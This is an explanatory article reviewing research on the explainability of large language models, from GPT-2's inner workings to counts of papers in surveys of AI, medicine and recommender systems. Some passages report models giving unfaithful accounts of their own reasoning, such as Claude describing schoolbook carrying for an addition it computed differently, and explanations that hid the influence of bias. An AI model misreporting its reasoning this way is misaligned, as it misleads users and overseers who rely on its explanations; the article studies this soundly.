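# Explainability and interpretability of large language models: what reviews of the research find, and why they call for more

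## What does it mean to explain a large language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. People use LLMs to answer questions, write prose and code, and carry out instructions. Developers don't program the steps by which a model reaches an output. The model learns them during training, and they are encoded in a large set of numbers. Research on explainability and interpretability tries to describe these steps in a way people can understand. Reviews of work on LLMs repeatedly report that there is too little of this research and that most studies aim to improve performance. Judging that complaint requires some knowledge of what happens inside a model and what would count as explaining it.

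### From prompt to prediction

In *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models*, a teaching notebook from Calvin University, students give the prompt "This weekend I plan to" to GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. It has 124,439,808 parameters, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed afterwards.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, here five, one for each word. Each token has a number in a vocabulary of 50,257 entries ("go", with the space before it, is number 467). The model looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers, for each token. These vectors capture some of the tokens' meaning. In a second notebook, Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, the best matches for the vector of "aunt", after "aunt" itself, include "niece", "grandmother" and "uncle".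 The individual numbers mean nothing to a reader, and the notebook shows one vector as a strip of colours, omitting the figures because they would be illegible. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, which preserves word order.

The five vectors pass through twelve layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. From each token's vector the model computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with matrices of parameters. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and weights the values accordingly:

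$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$, and $d$ is the length of the query. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A large weight on "weekend" at the position of "to" means that much of the value vector from "weekend" goes into the vector for "to". Each layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The second part, a feed-forward block, multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, so a token's vector changes by successive additions (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based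 Language Models*).

Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes a prompt. This prompt produces 49,920 of them (5 × 13 × 768), counting only the five vectors of 768 numbers before the first layer and after each of the twelve layers.

To predict the next token after "This weekend I plan to", the model multiplies the final vector at "to" by one more matrix. This gives a score for each of the 50,257 entries in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. "Go" gets 5.8%, "take" 5.3%, and "attend" 3.9%. For the prompt "To be or not to", the same model gives "be" 96.4%. A separate procedure then picks a token and appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser tool in which users can watch this last step. The pick usually involves chance, and a setting called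 temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities beforehand. If the procedure does pick "go", chance is part of the reason, because at these probabilities it would pick some other token in about 94 draws out of 100.

### Why the numbers are not yet an explanation

Anyone who has the parameters can recompute every step above and calculate how much each part of the model contributed to the score for "go". Ferrando and colleagues show that, because each part adds its output to a running total, the score is a sum of one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token vector (ignoring a rescaling step). But knowing how much a given head in layer nine contributed is not enough to determine what that head responds to, whether the word "weekend" mattered, or whether the same head would matter for "Next summer I hope to".

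Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, described this predicament for networks that classify images or play board games. Researchers know every weight and operation in such a network, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt they understood how it works. The two attributed this to the difficulty of compressing such networks into a short set of rules. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for Go, and a network that plays it well reflects the game's complexity. A system with broad knowledge of the world should be even harder to compress. The two researchers concluded that people understand how to train a network far better than they understand the trained network.

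Temperature and pressure describe a gas well without a list of its atoms, so a similar short description might be possible for a network. Lillicrap and Kording doubted that the analogy holds for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable while each brain cell may be unique, but they left open that someone may find a suitable intermediate language for artificial networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) starts from the same puzzle, that complete formal knowledge can exist alongside incomplete scientific knowledge, and treats finding the relevant variables in the computation as the task. The compressibility argument concerns short descriptions of everything a network can do. Explaining why one prompt led to one output requires much less, and may succeed even if the larger project fails.

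GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20,000 times as many as GPT-2. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a vector length of 7,168 for each token, compared with 768 in GPT-2. Moonshot published the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, on November 4, 2026, so outsiders can read every parameter of a very capable model, but they are not much closer to knowing why it writes what it does.

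### Explainability, interpretability and related terms

Researchers disagree on whether "explainability" and "interpretability" mean the same thing. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, use the terms interchangeably and define explainability as the ability to present a model's behaviour in terms humans understand. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, report that some authors do the same while others distinguish the two. Traditionally, a model is interpretable if a person can follow its workings without further processing, as with a linear regression or a small decision tree. Explainability applies when the model is too complex for that and people need secondary methods to say why it produced an output.

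By that standard no LLM is interpretable, which makes the distinction of little use for LLMs, so Atakishiyev and colleagues redraw it. They use "explainability" for the degree to which people can obtain reasons for a particular output. They use "interpretability" both for the degree to which people can understand how a model works inside and for the research that aims at this understanding. The choice of terms affects counts of papers, because a search for one term misses authors who prefer the other.

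Zhao and colleagues also separate local explanations, which concern the prediction for one specific input, from global ones, which concern how a model works overall. A local explanation would cover why GPT-2 favours "go" after "This weekend I plan to", while a global one would cover how it handles statements about the future in general. Researchers can trace the internal steps behind a single answer, so an explanation that looks inside a model can still be local.

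Almost all explanations of LLMs are post-hoc, meaning that they are produced after the fact for a model that was not designed to be understood. A small decision tree doesn't need a post-hoc explanation. If a bank's tree refuses every applicant below a certain income, the branch that an application took is the reason for the refusal. Post-hoc methods can be practical, and Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that those that highlight important words in the input generally work without altering or retraining the model. However, a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model's computation and can misrepresent it.

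Faithfulness is therefore distinct from plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what caused the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined the activations while Claude added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit exactly. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the method taught in school, in which one carries the 1. That method is a correct way to add the numbers, but it isn't the one Claude had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing it.

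That verdict depends on how good the inspection behind it is. Anthropic concedes that even on short prompts its method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it reveals may be produced by its tools rather than the model. Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so, as Sun explains, researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and sometimes give different answers. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, for instance, compares the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that changed the answer when another model edited them in the question. This comparison revealed explanations that hid the influence of bias on a social bias task, and misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answers to medical questions.

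An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. The full record of GPT-2's arithmetic for "This weekend I plan to" is as faithful as an account can be, but nobody would find it convincing. Sun therefore adds utility as a separate quality, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in research on hallucination, the production of false content, "faithful" often describes an output that sticks to what the user supplied. A summary can be faithful to its source text in this sense even if nobody knows why the model produced it.

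### Who wants explanations

Developers want explanations for debugging. Zhao and colleagues write that explanations can reveal, among other things, unintended biases, risks and room for better performance. They may be as technical as necessary, but they have to be faithful to how the model works, or developers will repair the wrong part.

A professional who uses a model mostly needs to decide whether to rely on one answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a model's explanation without checking it. If the explanation is unfaithful, the doctor can choose the wrong treatment and harm the patient. Fact-checkers have asked for explanations that point to the agreements and conflicts in the evidence behind a model's uncertainty. In the fact-checking user study that Sun includes, participants generally considered the evidence itself the most reliable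 source. For professionals, an explanation that points to the source documents may be more useful than any explanation of how the network works.

People affected by an output, such as the patient or someone refused a loan by a bank, may never see the model. They need a reason they can contest, and concealed bias like that in Matton's experiments would deprive them of it. Atakishiyev and colleagues connect these people's position to the "right to explanation", which they trace to a recital of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but is not binding by itself. Cambria, Malandri and colleagues (2024) go further in *XAI meets LLMs*, naming the GDPR as an example of regulation that mandates explainability. Regulators need explanations that let them check whether a company complies.

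Atakishiyev and colleagues add scientists who hope to extract new knowledge from models trained on large datasets, and companies that want their customers' trust. The commercial motive deserves some suspicion, because customers may trust a merely plausible explanation as much as a faithful one.

### Kinds of literature review

Reviews differ in how their authors find papers and how closely they read them, and their value as evidence of a gap depends on both. A systematic review answers a narrow question, such as whether explanations help doctors catch a model's errors, using all the studies found through a stated search and stated selection rules. Cambria and colleagues carried out a mapping study, which also relies on a search with stated rules. They describe this kind of review as having a broader question, more publications and less detailed reading, because its purpose is to sort a field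 into categories and look for trends and gaps. Medical researchers often write scoping reviews, which similarly chart what kinds of studies exist on a broad question, usually without grading their quality. In an ordinary survey, the authors discuss the work they consider important and need not say how they found it. Titles are a poor guide to which kind a review is, since the mapping study by Cambria and colleagues, *XAI meets LLMs*, has "survey" in its subtitle.

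If a mapping study or a scoping review places five of its 200 papers in some category, that category is small among the papers that the search found. The five may still be excellent, and more may exist under other keywords or in journals that the authors did not search. How to interpret the count also depends on which papers were collected. If the 200 are all the papers on LLMs in cardiology, and five of them explain an output, then such papers are a small share of cardiology research on LLMs. But if the authors collected only papers that mention explanation, the count does not show how much of the wider field works on it.

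A systematic review can establish more than an ordinary survey, but on a narrower question. Its authors read closely enough to tell whether the studies on that question are too few or too weak to answer it. An ordinary survey offers the judgement of people who know the field, which may well be right, but it cannot support a numerical claim because readers cannot tell what it left out.

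## What did a review of the whole field find, and does its count hold up?

Cambria and colleagues tried to map all the research, whatever its application, that combines LLMs with explainable AI (XAI), the older field that develops explanations for machine learning systems of every kind. They concluded that "only a handful of works" develop explanation methods for LLM-based systems. In their reading, more papers pursue better results on some task and produce interpretability as a byproduct. They published their keywords, selection steps and a table of papers, so readers can check how far the evidence supports these conclusions.

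### From 548,711 papers to 35

Most of the material came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Cambria and colleagues downloaded every computer science paper posted there from 2010 to October 2023, 548,711 in total. For peer-reviewed work, they started with 58 top-ranked artificial intelligence journals and dropped ten that dblp, a computer science bibliography, does not cover.

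They then searched titles and abstracts for papers with at least one term from each of two lists. The XAI list has 16 terms, among them "explain", "interpret", "black box", "feature importance", "causal inference" and "fairness". The LLM list has 44 terms, mostly names of models, from BERT (a Google model from 2018) to GPT-4.

The search returned 1,030 papers. Many had little to do with the subject, since a word like "explain" can appear in abstracts on any topic. The researchers checked the titles and abstracts by hand and removed 797, which left 233 that dealt with both XAI and LLMs. They considered that too many to review and kept 35, choosing them by average citations per year.

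Seventeen of the 35 papers are in the "to explain" group, for papers that try to show how LLMs work. One of these identifies the attention heads that GPT-2 uses to find the indirect object of a sentence. The "as feature" group holds papers that take explanations or descriptions from an LLM and use them in another task, such as training a smaller model to reason better. Discussion papers raise concerns about LLMs or deal with evaluation, but generate no explanations themselves. The survey by Zhao and colleagues is in this group.

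Cambria and colleagues end by calling on researchers who build on LLMs to plan for explainability from the design stage instead of treating it as a "nice-to-have" feature. They also call on XAI researchers to develop methods that can handle the complexity of LLMs and to present the results better, because current explanations are often too complex for people without technical training. These recommendations could be sound whatever the exact numbers are, but the diagnosis behind them, that most research focuses on performance and little on explanation, depends on those numbers.

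### Recounting the table

The table may be consistent with the diagnosis even though it has about twice as many rows under "to explain" (17) as under "as feature" (eight). Cambria and colleagues recorded a paper's goals separately from its group, so a paper under "to explain" may still aim mainly at better results, and their descriptions suggest that several do. The 25 rows and the seven discussion papers added in the text bring the total to 32, which leaves three of the 35 papers unaccounted for.

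Ten of the 17 papers explain language models or supply tools for explaining them. For instance, BertViz displays attention weights, ACDC automates the search for the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour, and Inseq collects methods that score the influence of each part of the input. Six others are mainly about getting better results. Rethinking with Retrieval uses outside knowledge to improve answers to complex questions, and Multi-Chain Reasoning compares several lines of reasoning for the same purpose. Chat-REC is a recommendation system. DSR-LM adds a formal logic module that raises accuracy on deduction tasks. Another paper uses GPT-3's descriptions of object categories to help a separate system classify images more accurately, and the sixth is a plan for combining LLMs with structured collections of facts. The remaining paper tests how well ChatGPT reasons about causes.

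The "as feature" group also contains papers that don't fit. Two of its eight papers examine explanations directly. One reports that the explanations LLMs write can be factually unreliable, and the other that a model's written reasoning can systematically misrepresent why it gave an answer. Four aim for better results, and one tests models on deliberately strange images. Cambria and colleagues do not describe the eighth, ChatGraph.

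| Group in the review | Explains language models or examines their explanations | Mainly seeks better results | Tests an ability | No description | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To explain" | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| "As feature" | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Both | 12 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 25 |

Some of these judgements are debatable. Polyjuice, one of the ten, uses GPT-2 to write altered versions of sentences for testing and explaining other models, so it explains LLMs only in a loose sense. SASC is counted as explanation because of its title, since the review's text does not discuss it. Moving two papers would change which column is larger, so the claim that the larger group is task-oriented depends on a margin of one or two papers, if it holds at all. The remark about byproducts is better supported. Five of the six performance papers in the "to explain" group also claim to offer better explanations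 or more transparency, and a reader who saw only their abstracts could take them for interpretability research.

### What the selection leaves out

The 35 papers are not a random sample of the 233, so sorting them more carefully would not settle how the wider field divides its effort. Ranking by citations probably favoured performance papers, because a technique that raises accuracy can attract citations from anyone who builds on LLMs, while a study of attention heads in GPT-2 will interest mainly specialists. It also made the choice among the newest papers haphazard, since they had hardly had time to collect citations. Cambria and colleagues did not classify the other 198 papers, so those papers' goals remain unknown. The phrase "only a handful" doesn't describe the wider field either, because a subset of 35 papers has to be small, however many papers exist.

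The keyword search returns some irrelevant papers and misses some relevant ones. "Fairness" finds papers that measure a model's bias without explaining it, and "falcon", "bloom" and "orca" are names of LLMs but also ordinary words. The researchers removed such papers by hand, but they could not notice relevant papers that the search never returned. The keyword list lacks "probing", a common technique that trains a small classifier to find out what information a model's activations contain. It also lacks "attribution" and "saliency", two terms for scoring the influence of parts of the input. The search finds papers on these techniques only if their titles or abstracts contain a listed word. Cambria and colleagues do not state whether "interpret" also matched "interpretability"; if it did not, the search would have missed a large part of the relevant literature.

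They also did not search conference proceedings, which contain much of the research on LLMs. The count could include a conference paper only if it was also on arXiv. These omissions make 233 a lower bound on the number of relevant papers.

The count is also old, since the search ended in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. For *LLLMs* (2025), a review of research on the limitations of LLMs, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues searched four subject areas of arXiv for papers with LLM-related terms in the title or abstract. They found 5,726 for 2022, 13,361 for 2023 and 27,700 for 2024. Even if the proportion about explanation stayed the same, the number of such papers would have doubled in the year after the search by Cambria and colleagues.

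### Other counts

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) used a similar search and found more than eight times as many papers. Its search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, returned 14,676 papers. An LLM then judged from titles and abstracts which of them used, proposed or discussed a method for interpreting systems that process text. It kept 2,009 papers from 2015 to 2024. One of the two researchers checked a random sample of 100 papers by hand, and 96% of those the LLM had marked as relevant were relevant. The check shows that few of the papers kept were irrelevant, but it does not measure how many relevant ones the search missed.

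Much of the difference between 233 and 2,009 comes from definitions. Calderon and Reichart included all kinds of language-processing models, and they accepted any approach that gives insight into a mechanism of the system, including attacks that expose its weaknesses. They also defined "LLM" more narrowly than Cambria and colleagues, whose list includes BERT. By Calderon and Reichart's labels, only 2.5% of the interpretability papers in language-processing research used an LLM in 2022 and 66.7% did in 2024, so a count of their LLM papers alone would be well below 2,009. Even so, they describe interpretability and analysis as one of the most prolific areas of language-processing research and report that output doubled with the arrival of LLMs, which is hard to reconcile with a handful of works.

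Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers all of AI, and so cannot isolate LLMs, but it has the advantage of a consistent count over several years. HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, used keywords to find papers on responsible AI at six leading conferences. It sorted them into four topics, and one paper can fall under several. Two of the topics appear here beside the total:

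| Papers at six conferences | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| All responsible AI | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

Papers on transparency and explainability increased by only 3% in two years, while responsible AI papers as a whole increased by 53%, so the topic's share fell from 40% to 27%. The topic still grew, and its smaller share may partly reflect authors now describing similar work as safety research. But the figures show no surge in explainability to match the surge in LLMs. A search that includes "fairness" also brings in a second field at least as large as explainability. HAI treats fairness and bias as a separate topic, which had 462 papers in 2025, more than transparency and explainability.

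Counts vary even for mechanistic interpretability, a single branch of the subject, which can look tiny or booming depending on the figure chosen. Researchers in this branch try to identify the internal parts and steps by which a network produces its behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for the phrase in Scopus, a database of publications, found nine publications in 2023 and 23 in 2024. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used an LLM to classify 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences in the same two years. They placed 19%, or about 117 papers, under mechanistic interpretability, compared with 32 in Scopus. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports 100 papers at three venues in 2025, after growth by a factor of 3.7.

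### What "under-addressed" can mean

The claim that LLM explainability is under-addressed may mean that there are few papers on it, that these papers are a small share of research, or that few of them solve the problem. Each meaning requires different evidence and a different remedy.

The field once had few papers, but it now has enough to fill many surveys, some of them on narrow parts of the subject. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), for example, covers only methods that describe a model's internal components in words, and leaves out methods that explain its final predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) uses formal criteria to select papers and emphasizes work from 2025 and 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, another review of mechanistic interpretability, followed in November 2026 and focuses on safety.

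Even so, calls for more research have continued. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), which sorts explanation methods by the type of transformer they apply to, repeats the complaint that the XAI literature lacks a systematic focus on LLMs. In the same year, Atakishiyev and colleagues wrote of an "imminent need for a thorough investigation". Authors commonly justify a survey by pointing to a gap, and they can do so whether the gap is growing or shrinking, so repeated complaints across reviews are weak evidence that papers are scarce.

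The claim about share has better support. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, collected 16,979 LLM-related arXiv papers from 2018 to 2023. The 233 papers that Cambria and colleagues found would be 1.4% of that total. This figure is rough because the two teams searched differently and 233 is an undercount. At the general AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks, about 8% of papers in 2025 concerned responsible AI. If roughly a quarter of those dealt with transparency and explainability, as in the six conferences together, these topics made up about 2% of all papers, which is a similar share.

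Language-processing researchers give interpretability more attention. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) lists 477 papers in the interpretability track of ACL and EMNLP, two leading language-processing conferences. These papers make up about 7% of the total, and the track is the sixth largest of 27.

Kostikova and colleagues identified 14,648 papers that discuss limitations of LLMs and grouped them by topic with two methods. Both methods produced topics for reasoning, hallucination, social bias and security, but neither produced one for interpretability. Transparency appears within a broad topic named trustworthiness, together with reliability and reproducibility, and papers on healthcare often mention the black-box nature of the models. Researchers apparently treat opacity less often as a separate limitation than as part of some other problem. But the grouping was based on passages that describe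 a limitation, and the abstract of a paper on a new interpretability method may not contain one, so the result is better evidence of which limitations researchers raise than of which topics they work on.

None of these reviews gives a standard for judging whether 2% or 7% is too little. Sixth place among 27 tracks does not look like neglect. A share can also fall while the amount of work grows, if the rest of the field grows faster. Anyone arguing for a larger share would have to show what additional explanation research would achieve and compare that with the value of the work it would displace.

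The claim that few papers solve the problem has the most evidence behind it. Moshkovitz and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of their 617 papers. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and only 11% included a study with users. Another question showed that 56% claimed to test faithfulness. These percentages are approximate, since the researchers agreed with the model on 88% of the 25 questions they answered themselves. The model also recorded what papers claimed without judging whether the tests were any good, and the sample leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

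Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Of these, 53% said they had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because it had rigorous research behind it. Although 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, about three quarters had found the methods at least moderately helpful. The survey is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. But a method can also help someone notice a pattern in the data or find a bug even if nobody has shown that it describes the model correctly.

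Most of this evidence concerns AI in general. Computer vision was the most common application among the 617 papers, at 46%, with language at 26%. Calderon and Reichart found a comparable pattern for language-processing models. They regard causal methods, which test what would have happened if some feature of the input had been different, as important for faithfulness, but only 5.2% of interpretability papers within language processing used them, and 1.9% of those in other disciplines. In those other disciplines, nearly half of the recent papers that used an LLM relied on explanations in ordinary language, which a researcher can get by asking the model. Calderon and Reichart find this rapid adoption concerning because the reliability of such explanations is still disputed.

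Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers in the field have worked in the wrong order, building methods before settling what the methods were for and how to tell whether they succeed. They exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding, and they do not ask anyone to stop developing methods. They consider the objection that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory lagging behind, and reply that deep learning had benchmarks on which everyone could see predictions improve, whereas XAI has no comparably clear signal of progress. Stanford HAI similarly reports that the standardized data needed to track explainability over time does not exist. If Moshkovitz and colleagues are right, recruiting more researchers, as Cambria and colleagues urge, will help only if the newcomers spend much of their effort finding out which explanations are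 correct and who can use them.

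## What do reviews of medicine, software and other uses find?

A review of all the LLM papers in one field can show what share of them try to explain a model, which most counts of the whole literature could not. Medicine has many reviews of LLM research, and several mention explainability, but some count papers that try to explain a model while others count papers that describe its opacity as a problem.

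### Research on explanation in medicine

The most direct count comes from *Large Language Model Architectures in Health Care*, a scoping review by Leiser, Guse and Sunyaev (2025). In January 2024 they searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and the preprint sites arXiv and medRxiv for papers that mention LLMs in general or name a model such as GPT, LLaMA or Bard. The search returned 1,842 results, and 114 remained after they removed duplicates, papers from before 2018 and papers on other subjects. They recorded what each paper tried to improve or investigate, and a paper could have several of these themes.

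Correctness was a theme in 89 of the 114 papers. Twelve papers dealt with explainability and five with interpretability. One paper evidently had both labels, so together they make 16 papers, or 14%. The review reports that 87 papers, or 85.09%, dealt with the wider group of performance themes. That count cannot be right, because the group includes the 89 papers on correctness. The 87 is probably a misprint for 97, which matches the percentage.

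Sixteen papers studied explanation, far fewer than the 89 on correctness but more than the nine on hallucination or the six on bias. Every theme other than correctness was small. Explanation's 14% share is also well above the 2% to 7% it seems to receive in AI research generally, although Leiser and colleagues defined explanation broadly.

Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, examined how researchers evaluate medical LLMs. Their systematic review covers 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024. Almost all of these studies measured accuracy, and other qualities were far behind:

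| Quality evaluated | Share of 519 studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.4% |
| Fairness, bias and toxicity | 15.8% |
| Robustness (whether answers hold up when the input varies) | 14.8% |
| Practical matters of deployment | 4.6% |
| Calibration and uncertainty (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right) | 1.2% |

The most common task, in 44.5% of studies, was testing medical knowledge, for instance with questions from licensing examinations. Only 5% of studies used data from real patient care.

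These figures show how narrow the testing was, but they are weak evidence about explainability. A study had to evaluate an LLM's performance to be included, and the search required a word such as "test", "evaluate", "assess" or "performance". A paper that analysed how a medical model works without scoring it would probably have been excluded. Bedi and colleagues also sorted the studies by seven qualities that did not include explainability, so their review doesn't show how many of the 519 studies offered explanations. By contrast, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, which covers 247 studies, has transparency and verifiability among its 11 categories.

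The share of studies counted as focusing on accuracy also depends on how a review labels them. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* compiles 81 studies from earlier reviews and sorts them by main emphasis. Only 41, about half, concentrated on accuracy, while 34 were descriptive and looked at matters such as usability, trust or plausibility. Bedi and colleagues allowed a study several labels, so it could count towards accuracy even if it also measured other things. The subject matter may also explain some of the difference between the reviews, since 70 of the 81 studies concerned mental health, where researchers have good reason to ask how users feel about a chatbot.

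Leiser and colleagues and Bedi and colleagues both finished searching in early 2024, and the literature has grown a lot since. *Exploring Bias in Medical Applications of Large Language Models* (Rao, Boutrous and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in progress whose broad search had found 15,976 records by June 2025 and 41,143 when it was updated a year later. That review is about bias, so these totals do not show how research on explanation has changed, but a share calculated from 114 papers in January 2024 may no longer hold.

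### Complaints about black boxes

In *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) counted the limitations of LLMs that patients could use directly, for example to ask about a disease. They searched five databases for studies from 2022 and 2023, kept 89 studies from 4,349 records, and coded the text of each one line by line for these limitations.

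Of the 89 studies that Busch and colleagues reviewed, 12 (13.5%) mentioned that the models are black boxes, while 78 mentioned incorrect output. The 12 studies named opacity as a drawback but did not necessarily try to address it, and their share is unrelated to the similar 14% that Leiser and colleagues found. Busch and colleagues also excluded papers limited to technology development, which is where researchers would normally present a new explanation method.

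Thirty-six studies objected that the company had not disclosed what data the model was trained on, and 20 reported problems with providing or checking references. Both complaints were more common than the complaint that the models are black boxes. People who tested these models for patients seem to have complained more often about missing information on sources than about missing information on how the models compute their answers.

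A later review shows a similar pattern. For *A systematic review of the limitations of large language models*, Khosravi, Zamaninasab and colleagues (2026) searched three databases in September 2025 for papers on the limitations of LLMs that produce health content. They kept 81 studies from the 5,453 references they found. Their table cites 47 studies for gaps in accuracy, five for a lack of transparency, and five for restricted access to the models' internals and updates. One study appears under both of the last two headings, so nine studies in all raised a lack of transparency or restricted access.

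Khosravi and colleagues excluded papers that had appeared only at conferences because they considered peer review there to be generally weaker. That view is common in clinical medicine, but leaving out conferences removes many of the papers most likely to discuss how a model works, as it did in the mapping study by Cambria and colleagues.

Low counts of complaints about opacity are hard to interpret. A clinician who asks ChatGPT 50 questions will notice the wrong answers and report them, but such a test doesn't measure opacity, which an author may mention in the discussion or leave out. The counts therefore reflect what the test can reveal, not how much opacity matters to patients or doctors.

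### Kidney care, where most models are not LLMs

In *From assistant to collaborator*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI for patients with end-stage kidney disease, who depend on dialysis or a transplant. They searched three databases for papers from January 2005 to June 2025 and kept 100 of 3,230 records. Ten of these studies used rules written by experts, 83 used machine learning, and seven used LLMs. Most of the 83 predicted a risk or a diagnosis from patient records or images. One model predicted drops in blood pressure during dialysis.

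Of the 83 machine-learning studies, 32 (39%) had no interpretability analysis. This figure is not evidence about LLMs, because the studies used different and mostly much smaller models. In 37 of the other 51, the researchers used SHAP, a method that scores how far each input, such as a blood value or the patient's age, pushed a prediction up or down.

About 61% of these studies offered some kind of explanation, compared with 14% of the health care LLM papers in the scoping review. The comparison is rough, because a kidney care study counted if it had even one SHAP chart, while Leiser and colleagues looked for papers with explanation as a theme. Part of the gap is probably because medical researchers add explanations when a ready-made tool gives results they can read. Many of the kidney models take a few dozen named measurements as input, and a doctor can make sense of a score for "age" or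 "albumin". An LLM takes in hundreds or thousands of tokens, including words like "the", whose scores mean nothing to a doctor.

The ten rule-based systems needed no such tool, because clinicians could inspect, dispute and change the rules. Six of the seven LLM studies used OpenAI's ChatGPT or a GPT-4 model, and the seventh used a model adapted to kidney medicine. Wang and colleagues write of a "renaissance" in interpretability with LLMs, because the models can give reasons in ordinary language. They also concede that the mechanism behind a decision remains opaque and that the reasons may include hallucinations. On this account, LLMs make decisions easier to discuss, but it is unclear whether anyone understands the decisions better.

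### Recommendations and software

Outside medicine, *On explaining recommendations with Large Language Models* (Said, 2025) reviewed work on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or products. Said searched a large computing bibliography for papers from November 2022 to November 2024 whose full text contained terms for recommender systems and LLMs and a word beginning with "expla". The search returned 232 papers, and Said kept six.

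Six out of 232 is a poor measure of how neglected the topic is, because a full-text search finds every paper that mentions LLMs and recommendations and uses the word "explain" anywhere. Most of the excluded papers did no more than that. Said also counted only papers in which an LLM wrote explanations of recommendations, so a study of how an LLM arrives at its recommendations would not have qualified unless the model also explained them. Said interprets the result as a sign that the research is at an early stage, which is plausible because the search covered only papers from the month of ChatGPT's release onward.

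In one of the six papers, Park and colleagues built a system that works out a user's preferences from a conversation and ranks items without any black-box model. GPT-2 then puts the reasons into words, and users can check them against the ranking. In another, Silva and colleagues used ChatGPT to produce both film recommendations and the reasons for them, so there is no separate ranking to check the reasons against. In a third, Lubos and colleagues used Llama 2 to explain the output of three types of recommender. Their 97 participants preferred its explanations to simpler ones and praised their detail and creativity, among other things, although creativity is not an obvious merit in an explanation meant to report what a system did.

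Said notes that texts of this kind tend to justify a recommendation from the user's point of view and do not analyse the algorithm. For example, telling a person that a film has the same director as an old favourite may help them decide whether to watch it, even if the director played no part in the recommendation.

In software engineering, a review of research on explaining transformers covers 32 studies. It included only work on explanation, so it doesn't show how common such work is in the field. Unlike doctors, programmers can test a model's output by running the code it writes, and they lose a few minutes if a test fails.

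### What reviewers count as an explanation

Reviewers apply "explainability" to at least three activities: adding sources to an answer, asking a model to account for its own reasoning, and analysing what happens inside it. Leiser and colleagues give examples of the first two from their 12 explainability papers. In one paper, the LLM added citations to its answers. In others, it explained examination questions to students or gave its reasons for diagnosing a mental health condition. These examples fit the definition they used, which requires explanations that make health information more plausible and comprehensible. A paper could meet that definition without finding out what caused any output.

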